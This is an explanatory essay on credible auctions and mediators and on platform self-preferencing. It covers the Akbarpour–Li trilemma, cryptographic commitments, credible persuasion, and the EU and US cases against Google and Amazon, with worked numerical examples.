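The definition covers more than auctions. Suppose a middleman passes a seller's price to a buyer and keeps a 10% commission. If the seller asks 100, the middleman can quote 120 and pocket the difference when the buyer accepts. Neither side notices unless they compare the price asked with the price quoted.

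The economist William Vickrey, who first analysed second-price auctions, suggested that a third party with no stake in the outcome should run them. Akbarpour and Li doubt that such people are easy to hire. Running an auction well takes effort that a contract can't fully specify, so auction houses such as Christie's and Sotheby's earn a share of the sale price, which gives them a reason to push it up.

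Bidders who expect cheating protect themselves by bidding less. If two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an honest second-price auction brings in 33 on average. An auctioneer who instead charges the winner's full bid averages 67 for as long as the bidders trust her. Once they stop trusting her, each bids half of what the object is worth to them, and the average price falls back to 33. In this example, the auctioneer ends up earning as much as she would have in an honest auction, but the bidders can no longer simply bid their true values.

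### Two properties out of three

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. The auctioneer can't charge more without the winner noticing, and selling to a lower bidder brings in less money, so an auctioneer who wants only revenue has no reason to cheat.

An ascending auction resists cheating for a different reason. The price rises until only one bidder remains. The auctioneer could invent bids to keep it rising, but she would risk losing the sale. Suppose values again lie between 0 and 100 and the second-last bidder quits at 60. The auctioneer can sell at 60 now. If she invents a rival and asks for 70, the remaining bidder accepts with probability 3/4, so she expects only 52.5.

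This protection depends on the starting price. If bidding began at zero and the rival quit at 20, the auctioneer could raise her average revenue from 20 to 31.25 by inventing bids up to 50. To be credible, she must announce a minimum price of 50 from the start. Akbarpour and Li write that the ascending auction "is credible because it is optimal".

Their main result is a trilemma. It assumes that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution $F$ with density $f$, that $v-(1-F(v))/f(v)$ rises with the value $v$, and that only the winner pays. Under these assumptions, no auction that maximises expected revenue has all three of the following properties.

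- It is static, meaning that each bidder acts once, without learning what the others have done.
- It is strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misstating their value, whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

Each pair of properties picks out one familiar format, apart from some technical exceptions.

| Auction, with the best minimum price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
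| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a static auction, the second and third properties conflict. For honesty to be safe, the winner's price must depend on what others bid, but the auctioneer can misreport bids the winner can't see. An ascending auction avoids this by letting the bidder learn about rivals bit by bit, before agreeing to each price.

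Online advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, so they can't use many rounds. Major advertising exchanges have moved from second-price to first-price auctions, and *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) attributes the move to a demand for transparency. Advertisers got a format they could check, but lost one in which they could safely bid honestly.

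### Where auctions stop being credible

First-price auctions lose their protection when the seller has private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) studies a seller who privately knows the lowest price she would accept, as the seller of a house usually does. In the paper's example (with amounts multiplied by 60), two bidders each value the object at 60 or 120, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 42. Her best first-price auction invites bids of 60 or 100 if her cost is 0, and accepts only 120 if her cost is 42.

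Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 100. She tells the second bidder that the minimum is 120, as if her cost were 42. Half the time the second bidder pays 120, and otherwise the seller goes back to the first and takes 100. She averages 110, and neither bidder can tell that she inflated the minimum. Banchio and colleagues prove that in their setting no static auction that maximises profit is credible. An ascending auction is still credible, because a seller who can return to the first bidder and continue the contest has no reason to inflate the minimum. A descending auction may not be, since the seller can quietly lower the minimum for the last bidder after several others have turned her down. Announcing the minimum price publicly makes the first-price auction credible again, unless the seller colludes with one bidder before the announcement.

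*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) removes another protection. A first-price auction is safe if bidders will refuse to pay more than their bid, but the paper considers bidders who can't commit to refusing. With two bidders and values between 0 and 100, someone who values the object at 80 bids 40. The auctioneer can infer the 80 from the bid and come back, perhaps under another name, with an offer just under 80. The bidder still gains slightly by accepting, so the first-price auction fails. With a single bidder, only a fixed price of 50 survives, whatever the bidder has said. Sornwanee has in mind digital platforms that collect what users tell them and set prices later, where users may not know they have placed a bid.

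Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* that the trilemma also holds in markets where buyers compete for shared capacity, such as computing power or network bandwidth. Their running example is a personal AI agent that buys computing services in a smart building from an operator who may also own the equipment. In their small computed examples, altering prices raised the operator's revenue by at most 0.02% of the total value that the market created, and inventing buyers raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither form of cheating reduced the total value. A modest penalty or a little concern for reputation might be enough to deter cheating for such small gains, though an operator with millions of transactions might still find it worthwhile.

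Lovén and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is for the operator to publish the bids or commit to them in sealed form. The second is for it to have no share in the revenue, but this fails if the operator has even a small ownership stake. Neither remedy stops a supplier who is paid a share of the proceeds from understating its capacity.

### Sealed commitments

Ferreira and Weinberg use cryptographic commitments to get around the trilemma. A commitment works like a locked box. Nobody can read the number inside until the sender opens it, and the sender can't change it after sending it. Their auction uses these commitments in two rounds.

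1. Each bidder sends a locked bid to the auctioneer, who forwards the locked bids to everyone.
2. Each bidder opens their bid to the auctioneer, who forwards the opened bids to everyone. The highest bidder wins and, above the minimum price, pays the second-highest bid.

The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of 79 after seeing the 80, but she can submit fake locked bids in advance. Suppose she submits 60, 70, 79, 90 and 100, and the real bids turn out to be 80 and 50. She opens the first three fake bids and leaves the other two locked, claiming that those bidders lost their connection. The winner then pays 79 instead of 50.

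Ferreira and Weinberg therefore charge a fine for every bid that stays locked and pay it to the winner. With a fine of 20, hiding the 90 and the 100 costs the auctioneer 40, while the fake 79 earns her only 29 more than an honest sale. They prove that a large enough fine makes the auction credible if very high values are at least roughly as rare as in an exponential distribution. If they are somewhat more common, the auction is almost credible, and for some distributions no fine is large enough. Akbarpour and Li also point out the practical difficulty of building the system and persuading bidders that it works as the auctioneer claims.

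### When only the totals are public

Many mediators recommend or grade instead of selling. People who rely on them often can't see how the mediator chose each message, but they can see how many times it sends each one. For example, universities publish how many students get each grade. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask what an information designer can achieve if it may tamper with its rule as long as those totals stay the same.

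Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, 30 good and 70 bad. Buyers will buy a car at the going price if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The dealer announces that all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones will pass inspection, just as the prosecutor's investigation incriminated the guilty and some of the innocent. Buyers then buy all 60 cars that pass. A sale is worth 2 to the dealer whatever the car's quality, while an unsold car is worth 1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. She therefore gains by passing 60 bad cars instead and keeping the good ones, which still leaves 60 cars that pass and 40 that fail.

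Suppose a school grades 100 students, of whom 30 are able, and employers hire those who pass. The school gains 2 from placing an able student and 1 from placing a weak one. It would lose 1 each time it passed a weak student in place of an able one, so employers can trust its grades.

| Sender's payoff per 100 cars or students | Dealer | School |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the announced rule | 120 | 90 |
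| Swaps all the good ones for bad ones, with 60 still passing | 150 | 60 |
| Nobody believes the messages | 30 | 0 |

Buyers can foresee the dealer's temptation, so she ends up in the last row and sells nothing. The general test compares outcomes before and after a swap. If the sender's payoff is $u(\theta,a)$ when the truth is $\theta$ and the receiver does $a$, then for any two pairs that occur under the rule we need

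$$u(\theta,a)+u(\theta',a')\ \ge\ u(\theta,a')+u(\theta',a).$$

The dealer's rule is not credible, because she gets 2 from selling a good car and keeping a bad one but 3 from doing the reverse. The school's rule is credible, because the school gets 2 from following it and only 1 from swapping. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when no such swap is profitable, including swaps around longer cycles.

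A sender who cares only about what the receiver does always passes this test. The prosecutor in the earlier example wants only convictions, so publishing the conviction rate would be enough to make his rule credible. But he passes only because he doesn't care whom the judge convicts. If a guilty defendant pays him to swap that defendant's report with an innocent defendant's, the totals stay the same and he fails the test. Public totals therefore do little to stop individuals from capturing a mediator.

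### The secret rule in Chicken

The neutral mediator in Chicken recommended "both yield" half of the time and each one-sided outcome a quarter of the time, giving each player an average payoff of 5.25. Suppose a mediator who favours row announces this rule but secretly picks "row dares, column yields" three quarters of the time and "row yields, column dares" the rest of the time. Column still hears "yield" in three rounds out of four, as the announced rule requires. Row's average payoff rises to 5.75 and column's falls to 3.25.

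This is more than the 5.56 that row could get from an openly biased mediator whom column can refuse. A secretly biased mediator can exceed that limit because column doesn't know to refuse. Row may well notice that it hears "dare" three times as often as announced, but it has no reason to complain.

How far the mediator can go depends on what column is able to check.

| What column can check | Best result for row without detection | Column gets |
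|---|---|---|
| One round only | 7 | 2 |
| How often column hears "yield" | 5.75 | 3.25 |
| How often each driver hears "yield" | 5.25 | 5.25 |

In a single round, the mediator can choose "row dares, column yields", which happens a quarter of the time under the announced rule anyway. Over many rounds, Lin and Liu's test needs only two sets of totals, because the mediator could keep both unchanged only by replacing one outcome of each one-sided kind with one "both yield" and one "both dare". That would cut row's combined payoff from 9 to 6, so a mediator who favours row wouldn't do it. However, column can directly check only its own set and depends on row, who gains from the cheating, for the other.

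Column is better protected if it also sees what row does. Under the announced rule, row dares in only a third of the rounds in which column hears "yield", so the probability that row dares in three consecutive such rounds is 1/27, or about 4%. Under the secret rule, row dares in all of them, so column would soon become suspicious.

A patient mediator can cheat less often. If it uses the secret rule in one round out of ten, row dares in 40% of the rounds in which column hears "yield", instead of 33%. Column would need to watch roughly 320 such rounds to have an 80% chance of noticing this with a 5% risk of a false accusation, and would have lost about 85 points by then. Advertisers who bid thousands of times a day can collect evidence on that scale, but governments that negotiate one peace treaty can't.

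### Comparing notes

Participants can detect more departures from an announced rule by sharing what they know. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) measures how many people must do so to expose a departure. Each possible departure is assigned the size of the smallest group whose combined information rules out every innocent explanation. The largest of these sizes, over all departures and all reports, is the rule's auditability index. Bidders' inability to see one another's bids has led to many accusations against online advertising auctions, including an antitrust suit against Google.

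A first-price auction has an index of two, while a second-price auction has the highest index possible, because some departures can be exposed only by all the bidders together. Akbarpour and Li make the same point from the auctioneer's side. If even one bidder won't share their bid, the auctioneer can blame the high price on that bidder.

School admissions show the same contrast. Many American districts use a rule called immediate acceptance, under which each school permanently admits pupils who ranked it first, in order of priority, before it considers anyone else. A pupil who loses a place to another can compare rankings and priorities with that pupil, so two people are enough to expose any error. Under deferred acceptance, which Boston, New York and Chicago use, schools hold places provisionally, and a pupil rejected by one school may displace someone at the next. One pupil's result can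 therefore depend on everyone else's choices, and exposing some departures from the rule requires information from all of them. Immediate acceptance is easier to check, but only deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, meaning that parents can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

Errors are common enough that binding the mediator to its announced rule matters. In Chicago, an inspector general reviewed more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed the audit. Some principals didn't know the rules, and others favoured the children of employees. In Boston, a pupil's tutor discovered in 2020 that the city had wrongly kept dozens of applicants out of its selective schools.

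Möller (2025), in *Transparent Matching Mechanisms*, considers what individual pupils can detect if they see everyone's final place and priority but not everyone's preferences. Suppose one pupil has priority at the north school and prefers the south, while another has priority at the south school and prefers the north. A rule called top trading cycles would let them trade. If the authority instead leaves each where they have priority, each assumes that the other didn't want to move. With deferred acceptance, the authority can produce a different outcome undetected only if it still respects everyone's priorities. Announcing deferred acceptance therefore binds the authority to respect priorities, which is the property most parents probably care about, but not to follow the rule in every detail.

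Comparing notes doesn't work as well when the rule is random. After one round of Chicken, the drivers can't show, even together, that the mediator cheated by choosing "row dares", since the announced rule sometimes gives that result. They could instead use locked numbers to control the draw. The mediator and both drivers each lock a number from 0 to 3 in a box and exchange the boxes. The drivers then open theirs to the mediator alone, who adds all three numbers and divides by four. A remainder of 0 or 1 means "both yield", 2 means "row dares" and 3 means "column dares". After the round, all three boxes are opened to everyone. If column picks its number at random, row and the mediator can't bias the draw, even together.

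But the mediator can still privately tell row what it told column. Row then dares whenever column yields, and the payoffs are again 5.75 and 3.25. The opened numbers would show that the draw was fair and that row often disobeyed, but not who gave row the information.

If the mediator only carries information from one party to another, the parties can avoid depending on it by sending messages along two separate routes. *Robust Communication on Networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) proves that two routes with no intermediary in common are necessary and sufficient for a sender and a receiver to do as well as if they could talk directly, whatever the intermediaries want. Two routes are also enough to achieve everything that a trustworthy mediator between them could. The guarantee holds as long as at most one intermediary cheats at each stage, and it requires more than sending copies and taking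 a majority vote. With three copies on three routes, one intermediary can alter the first copy and another can alter the second at a later stage, so the receiver gets three different messages. The paper's protocol solves this with group meetings and repeated cross-checks, and takes 28 rounds in a small example. The result covers only games with one informed sender and one receiver, so it doesn't apply to the drivers in Chicken.

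### A faithful mediator can still be biased

Binding a mediator to its rule does not make the rule fair. A mediator who favours row can announce that it will always pick "row dares, column yields", and then do so. This rule is credible because the mediator has no reason to break it, whereas the even-handed rule is not credible if column can check only one round. Akbarpour and Li observe that the auctioneer in their game can turn any equilibrium into one in which she keeps her promise by changing the promise to match what she does.

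A rule can be both credible and openly unequal. When an auctioneer expects some bidders to value the object more than others, her best ascending auction handicaps those bidders. One of them may have to offer \$100 to beat another bidder's \$50. The auctioneer follows this rule faithfully because it makes her the most money.

A mediator may also be able to profit while following a rule that everyone can check. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (Ferreira and Parkes, 2023) studies cryptocurrency exchanges in which traders swap two kinds of token with a shared pool. The price depends on what the pool holds, and an intermediary called a miner decides the order of trades. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each token, and every trade must keep the product of the two amounts at 10,000. A user who buys 10 of the first token would pay 11.11 of the second if no one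 traded before them. If the miner buys 10 first, for 11.11, the user pays 13.89. The miner then sells its 10 for 13.89, making a profit of 2.78, which equals the user's loss.

Ferreira and Parkes propose an ordering rule that anyone can verify. Whenever earlier trades have pushed the price above its starting level, a sale must come next if one is waiting. A miner that bought ahead of a user would then have to sell its tokens back before the user bought, and would gain nothing. Under this rule, a miner can't profit from including a user's trade at a worse price than the user would have paid alone. They also prove that under any ordering rule, some combinations of trades let the miner make a risk-free profit while obeying the rule, so a good rule can limit the harm to users without removing the miner's stake.

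Credibility also depends more on motives than this view suggests. By definition, it depends on whether a particular mediator would profit from cheating, and in auctions that mediator wants revenue. Suppose the auctioneer in a first-price auction earns a 10% commission, and the bids are again 80 and 50. Selling to the lower bidder costs her 3 in commission. If the object is worth 60 to him, he gains 10 by winning at 50, so he can afford to pay her more than 3. The higher bidder sees only that he lost. An auction that is credible when the auctioneer wants a high price may therefore not be credible once a bidder has captured her. The two bidders could expose the cheating by comparing bids, but one of them paid for it. Publishing the winning price would solve the problem, because the higher bidder would see that a bid of 50 had beaten his 80.

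It is safe to ignore a mediator's motives only if the parties can detect every departure from the rule, including those that a mediator with the expected motives would not find profitable. Möller's definition of transparency requires this. He proves that strategy-proof rules that are efficient, or that always respect priorities, are transparent only if they let people choose in turn, each taking their favorite of what is left.

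Even when the mediator is bound to its rule, someone has to choose that rule, and it may be biased. Binding lets the column player see a bias before deciding whether to take part, which helps only if that player has an alternative.

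## Platforms that run a market and compete in it

Businesses often have no good alternative to a dominant online platform, which may also compete with them. Amazon runs a marketplace for other sellers and sells its own brands there. Google ranks hotel-booking sites and runs its own hotel search. In online advertising, Google has acted for both buyers and sellers while running the auction between them. A platform engages in self-preferencing when it favours its own products over those of rivals that use the platform. Peitz (2022) notes in *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA* that the issue had come up with marketplaces, search engines and app stores before the European Union legislated on it.

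A regulator can restrict how a platform acts on its stake in the market, or remove the stake by making the company stop either running the market or competing in it. Removing the stake is hard to reverse, and it makes sense only if the stake does serious harm that restrictions can't prevent.

### How a platform can favour itself

The most visible way a platform can favor its own products is to rank them above those of other sellers, which matters because few shoppers look far down a list of results. Regulators also worry about platforms using other sellers' data and charging higher fees on their products, according to the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research (2025).

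Default placement can matter as much as ranking. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon chooses one offer to put behind the main purchase button, known as the Buy Box. Shoppers who don't open the full list never see the others. *Steering in One Click* examines whether Amazon uses the Buy Box to steer shoppers to its own offers.

A marketplace operator also has sales data for every seller. If an independent seller launches ten products and one succeeds, the platform can copy that one without paying for the nine failures. Madsen and Vellodi (2021) model platforms that use marketplace data in this way. Fees give the platform a further advantage, because rivals must pay them, while any fees its own product division pays stay within the company.

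A platform that runs auctions can write the rules in its own favour. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, lists several such rules in Google's advertising business, including "Last Look", which let Google's exchange see the best outside bid before making its own. Suppose the best outside bid for an advertising space is \$3, and an advertiser on Google's exchange would pay up to \$4. If all bids were sealed, the advertiser would have to guess and might bid \$3.50. With a last look it can bid \$3.01, so the website selling the space gets 49 cents less. The outside bidder is also worse off, because it wins only when nobody on Google's exchange thinks the space is worth more than \$3. Because the rule itself favoured Google, the company didn't need to break it in secret, as a dishonest auctioneer does.

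### When favouritism helps customers

Favouritism doesn't always hurt customers. De Cornière and Taylor (2016), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, find that its effect on them depends on whether the payoffs of firms and customers are congruent or conflicting. Payoffs conflict when a firm earns more from each customer by offering a worse deal, such as a higher price. They are congruent when a better offer also earns the firm more per customer. For example, visitors stay longer on a good ad-funded website and see more ads.

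Suppose a platform recommends one of two hotels to each customer, and customers follow the recommendation. The hotels have no costs, and the amount by which a customer values the first hotel above the second is equally likely to be anything from −\$10 to \$10. If the platform recommends the better deal to each customer, both hotels charge \$10. Now suppose the platform overstates the first hotel's value by \$6 when deciding which hotel to recommend. The first hotel has less need to compete and raises its price to \$12, while the second cuts its price to \$8. The platform sends 60% of customers to the more expensive hotel, and customers are 50 cents worse off on average.

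The next example replaces the hotels with two free websites, and customers' tastes vary as before. A site of quality $q$ is worth an extra $q$ dollars to each visitor, earns $q$ dollars per visitor from advertising, and costs $0.0875q^2$ per potential visitor to build. With neutral recommendations, both owners choose a quality of 4. If the platform favors the first site by \$1, its owner expects more visitors, which makes improvements more profitable, and raises its quality to 6. The second site's owner lowers its quality to 2. The platform then sends 75% of visitors to the better site. A few of them would have preferred the other one, but the average visitor is about 38 cents better off than with neutral recommendations.

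This benefit would become a tiny loss if quality cost 50% more. The second site also loses three quarters of its profit, which might drive it out of business, and the example doesn't count what visitors would lose if it closed.

The distinction suggests that favouring its own products affects users differently depending on the platform. Amazon's own batteries and cables compete largely on price, so favouring them is likely to hurt shoppers. Google's free translation and sports pages compete mainly on quality, so users may gain when Google favours them, even as rival sites lose. According to de Cornière and Taylor, the best policy also depends on which case applies, and a rule that works under conflict may do little good under congruence.

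### Banning the dual role

Banning a platform from selling on its own marketplace stops it from favouring its own products there, but also stops those products from competing with other sellers'. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, find that such a ban can harm consumers even if the platform would otherwise copy products and favour its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, it is better to prevent the copying and favouritism but let the platform keep selling.

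A simple example shows why. An independent seller has a product worth \$100 to each shopper. The platform's own version is worth \$80, and many small sellers offer a basic version worth \$60. None of these products costs anything to make, but the platform charges independent sellers a commission of \$10 per sale. Competition therefore brings the price of the basic version down to \$10, so a shopper who buys it gains \$50.

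If the platform hides the independent seller's product, its own version has to beat only the basic one, so it can charge \$30. If it must treat rivals equally, it will cut its price to as low as \$10, because below that it would rather collect the commission. Its version would then give shoppers a gain of \$70, so the independent seller can charge at most \$30. If the platform may not sell at all, the independent seller has to beat only the basic version and charges \$50.

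| Rule | Who makes the sale | Price | Shopper's gain | Independent seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform may sell and hide rivals | Platform | \$30 | \$50 | \$0 |
| Platform may sell but must treat rivals equally | Independent seller | \$30 | \$70 | \$20 |
| Platform may not sell | Independent seller | \$50 | \$50 | \$40 |

In this example, a ban on the dual role leaves shoppers no better off than unrestrained self-preferencing, while equal treatment is worth \$20 more to them. The independent seller prefers the ban. If a \$20 profit is too small to justify developing its product, equal treatment loses its advantage for shoppers. The platform's version then competes only with the basic one, so it sells for \$30 and shoppers gain \$50, the same as under the ban. The example also assumes that equal treatment can be enforced and that the commission stays at \$10 under every rule.

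Economists disagree about how the dual role affects commissions. In *Online trade platforms*, Bedre-Defolie and Anderson set out conditions under which a platform that sells on its own marketplace harms consumers and sellers. In a model by Etro, such a platform charges a lower commission than a pure marketplace would, and consumers gain, if demand for its own products is less sensitive to price than demand for other sellers' products. If demand for its own products is more sensitive, the commission is higher and consumers lose.

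The commission can also discourage self-preferencing. Suppose a rival sells a product for \$20 and the platform takes 15%, or \$3. The platform gives up that \$3 whenever it steers a shopper to its own version, so steering pays only if it earns more than \$3 on its own sale. It may earn more because its version is better or cheaper to supply, in which case shoppers may gain too. *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (Etro, 2023) surveys recent theory and concludes that the conditions for harmful self-preferencing are rarely met. Etro disclosed in the paper on commissions that he was consulting for Amazon.

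Platforms have different motives in other models. In *Hybrid Platform Competition*, Li, Li and Luo (2026) find that platforms competing with one another add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to push other sellers out. In *Retailer-led Marketplaces*, Shelegia and Hervas-Drane find that a retailer can use control of its storefront to soften competition. The theory doesn't settle whether shoppers gain or lose overall, so the answer depends largely on what platforms do in practice.

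### What a high ranking can show

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had a panel of participants install a browser extension that recorded their Amazon searches, including the results they saw and the products' characteristics. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar recorded characteristics. The researchers estimated this extra prominence at 30% to 60% of what Amazon gives to sponsored products, whose sellers pay for placement.

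Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, collected more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. After adjusting for a few basic product characteristics, he found that Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher on average than other products. This advantage was large compared with the same estimate for 142 other popular brands.

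Neither result proves bias, because a neutral algorithm might also rank Amazon's products highly. Suppose fast delivery is worth ten places in a neutral ranking, and all of Amazon's products have it but only half of the others do. Amazon's products would then rank five places higher on average without favouritism. A researcher therefore has to separate paid places from unpaid ones and compare products that appear in the same search and have similar prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and delivery times. Even then, as Waldfogel points out, platform brands may differ in important ways that the data don't record.

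Adding more controls can also hide real bias. Past sales are a good guide to what shoppers want, but if Amazon has favoured a product for years, its past sales are high partly for that reason. Controlling for them would then make the favouritism look like popularity.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if a different one could increase a weighted sum of what sellers and consumers gain. They compare two kinds of test for bias. One adjusts for product characteristics, as above, and the other looks at how much products gain from a high position. Suppose moving up to fifth place brings an independent product 30 extra sales and an Amazon product 20. A platform maximizing sales would have given the place to the independent product.

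The second test's advantage is that shoppers respond to features a researcher can't see. But the researcher has to separate the effect of position from the product's own popularity, which usually requires an experiment or something close to one. The gap in sales also may not reflect bias. If Amazon's product is much cheaper, 20 buyers of it may gain more in total than 30 buyers of the other.

Comparing rankings over time avoids some of these problems, since a product's hidden qualities don't usually change overnight. In September 2023 the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a platform large enough to fall under its Digital Markets Act. According to Waldfogel, the ranking advantage of Amazon's products fell from 30 places to 20 shortly afterwards, while the rankings of other major brands didn't change. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become less appealing at just that moment, so at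 least part of the original advantage was probably favouritism.

The cause of the change is less certain. It also appeared outside Europe, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in the same month. MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* also reports research showing that Amazon's products began to disappear from search results in 2023. If the highest-ranked ones disappeared, the average advantage would have shrunk even without a change to Amazon's algorithm.

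A later experiment, reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), tested how much Amazon's brands matter to shoppers by hiding the brands from some participants on Amazon's American site. Those participants bought products similar to Amazon's in most observable ways, and they didn't search harder or shop more at other retailers' sites.

This suggests that shoppers usually lose little, at least in the short run, when Amazon steers them to one of its own brands, and that they would not greatly miss those brands if a ban removed them. Independent sellers have more at stake, because prominence may decide who makes the sale when products are such close substitutes. The experiment changed only what participants saw, so sellers had no reason to change their prices, and the researchers had to use a model to estimate wider effects.

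### Google Search in Europe

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its comparison-shopping service a better position in search results than rival services, a decision the EU's highest court upheld in 2024. The Commission ordered equal treatment but left the method to Google, which let rival services bid for places in its shopping advertisements. This doesn't seem to have solved the problem. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that a Stockholm court found the abuse had never stopped, in a damages case brought by Klarna Technologies that cost Google about £950 million.

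Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The rule has applied to Google since March 2024. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google had broken this rule by favouring its own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games.

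PPC Land describes the three things the Commission had to establish:

1. Google shows a service in its search results that is distinct from the search engine itself.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably, for instance with pictures, filters or a better position.

Google argued that the Commission had no evidence of harm to users or rivals, and the Commission replied that the law did not require any. It also rejected Google's argument that services are similar only if users treat them as alternatives. The rule is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also prohibits favouritism that helps users, as in the example of the two websites. Even the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire" counts as a service that Google favours.

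The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of the worldwide annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The legal maximum was 10%. Google had 60 days to comply, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence from its own. If it didn't, it risked further penalties of up to 5% of turnover.

Google introduced a new layout on 8 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that one specialised search service now appears at the top of the page, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants, without features such as real-time prices. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* that Google has changed the units for comparison sites and added separate ones for suppliers. Google's algorithm still decides the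 order.

A Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's 29-year history. Stanciuc points out that all the figures behind this claim are Google's own. Google has an interest in making the rule look harmful. Still, the claim is plausible in part, since some users probably liked seeing prices on the results page. An independent experiment of the kind that Farronato and colleagues ran on Amazon would help settle it.

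The European Commission called Google's proposed changes to free services "substantial progress towards compliance" in its announcement, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The €890 million includes a separate fine over Google's app store. The same day, European industry groups warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved. The decision didn't cover Google's AI-generated answers, and the Commission and Google are still discussing how the rule should apply to them.

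### Google's advertising exchange

When someone opens a news site, software auctions the advertising space on the page while it loads. The publisher uses a program called an ad server to offer the space, advertisers use buying tools to bid, and an exchange runs the auction. Google owns a leading product at each stage. Its ad server is DFP, its exchange is AdX, and its most popular buying tool is AdWords.

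In April 2025, US federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this market and unlawfully tied its exchange to its ad server. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted the court to order a sale of both. On 2 September 2026 she refused, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports.

According to Montoya, who criticises the ruling, the judge thought that a breakup would be too complex, that sharing data and connecting Google's products to rivals' would serve the same purpose, and that courts don't normally order sales in tying cases. Another reason was that the government hadn't secured a buyer, although possible buyers testified that they couldn't commit before examining the business. The judge also thought that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

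The remedies are nevertheless substantial. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google's exchange must submit real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both its exchange and its ad server must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. The court banned self-preferencing in bidding, and Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work. Montoya adds that Google may not route AdWords bids to its own exchange unless this serves the advertiser's goals. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the government had asked for 15. The court also rejected almost all the provisions against retaliation and did not apply the remedies to DV360, the buying tool that large advertisers use.

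By early October, the Justice Department and Google were still arguing over the text of the final judgment, including the deadline, the monitor's powers and access to data (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The Justice Department has praised the remedies but has not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

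The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion about much the same conduct. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and took the view that only selling part of the business would end the conflict of interest. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this position with the American ruling. As of September 2026, neither jurisdiction had made Google sell anything.

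### The cases against Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that Amazon ranks its own products above ones it "knows are of better quality", as Waldfogel quotes the complaint. That allegation goes further than the research on rankings, which can't show what Amazon knew. If internal documents support it, they would rule out many of the innocent explanations researchers must consider. The trial had not begun as of September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

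In Europe, Amazon settled an earlier case in 2022 by making binding promises not to use other sellers' private data for its own retail business and to treat their offers equally when choosing one for the Buy Box. Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026) lists this among the main self-preferencing cases. In March 2024 the Commission announced a further inquiry into whether Amazon favours its own brands in breach of Article 6(5), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced European Commission investigation into Amazon's alleged self-preferencing* (2024).

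### Equal treatment, monitoring or separation

Equal-treatment duties have a mixed record. In the shopping case, Google's first attempt at equal treatment left it in breach again nine years after the original fine. One difficulty is that identical rules can have unequal effects when the platform owns one of the participants. Suppose the winner of an auction for an advertising place pays the second-highest bid, and a rival bids \$1.00 while Google's shopping service bids 60 cents. If Google's service raises its losing bid to 90 cents, the rival pays 30 cents more, and the money goes to the service's parent company. An independent bidder would have no reason to do this. The danger disappears only if the shopping service really acts as a separate business.

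Amazon's case is more encouraging. Its products lost a third of their ranking advantage shortly after Amazon was designated under the Act, about six months before its duties took effect. If regulation caused this, the prospect of enforcement was enough to change Amazon's conduct. But its products kept an advantage of 20 places, and nobody has shown that shoppers or independent sellers ended up better off.

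Monitoring works best where outsiders can see the results. Anyone can search Amazon and record what comes up, as Waldfogel did millions of times. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) proposes that regulators routinely use software for similar monitoring, because conduct in digital markets is unusually easy to observe.

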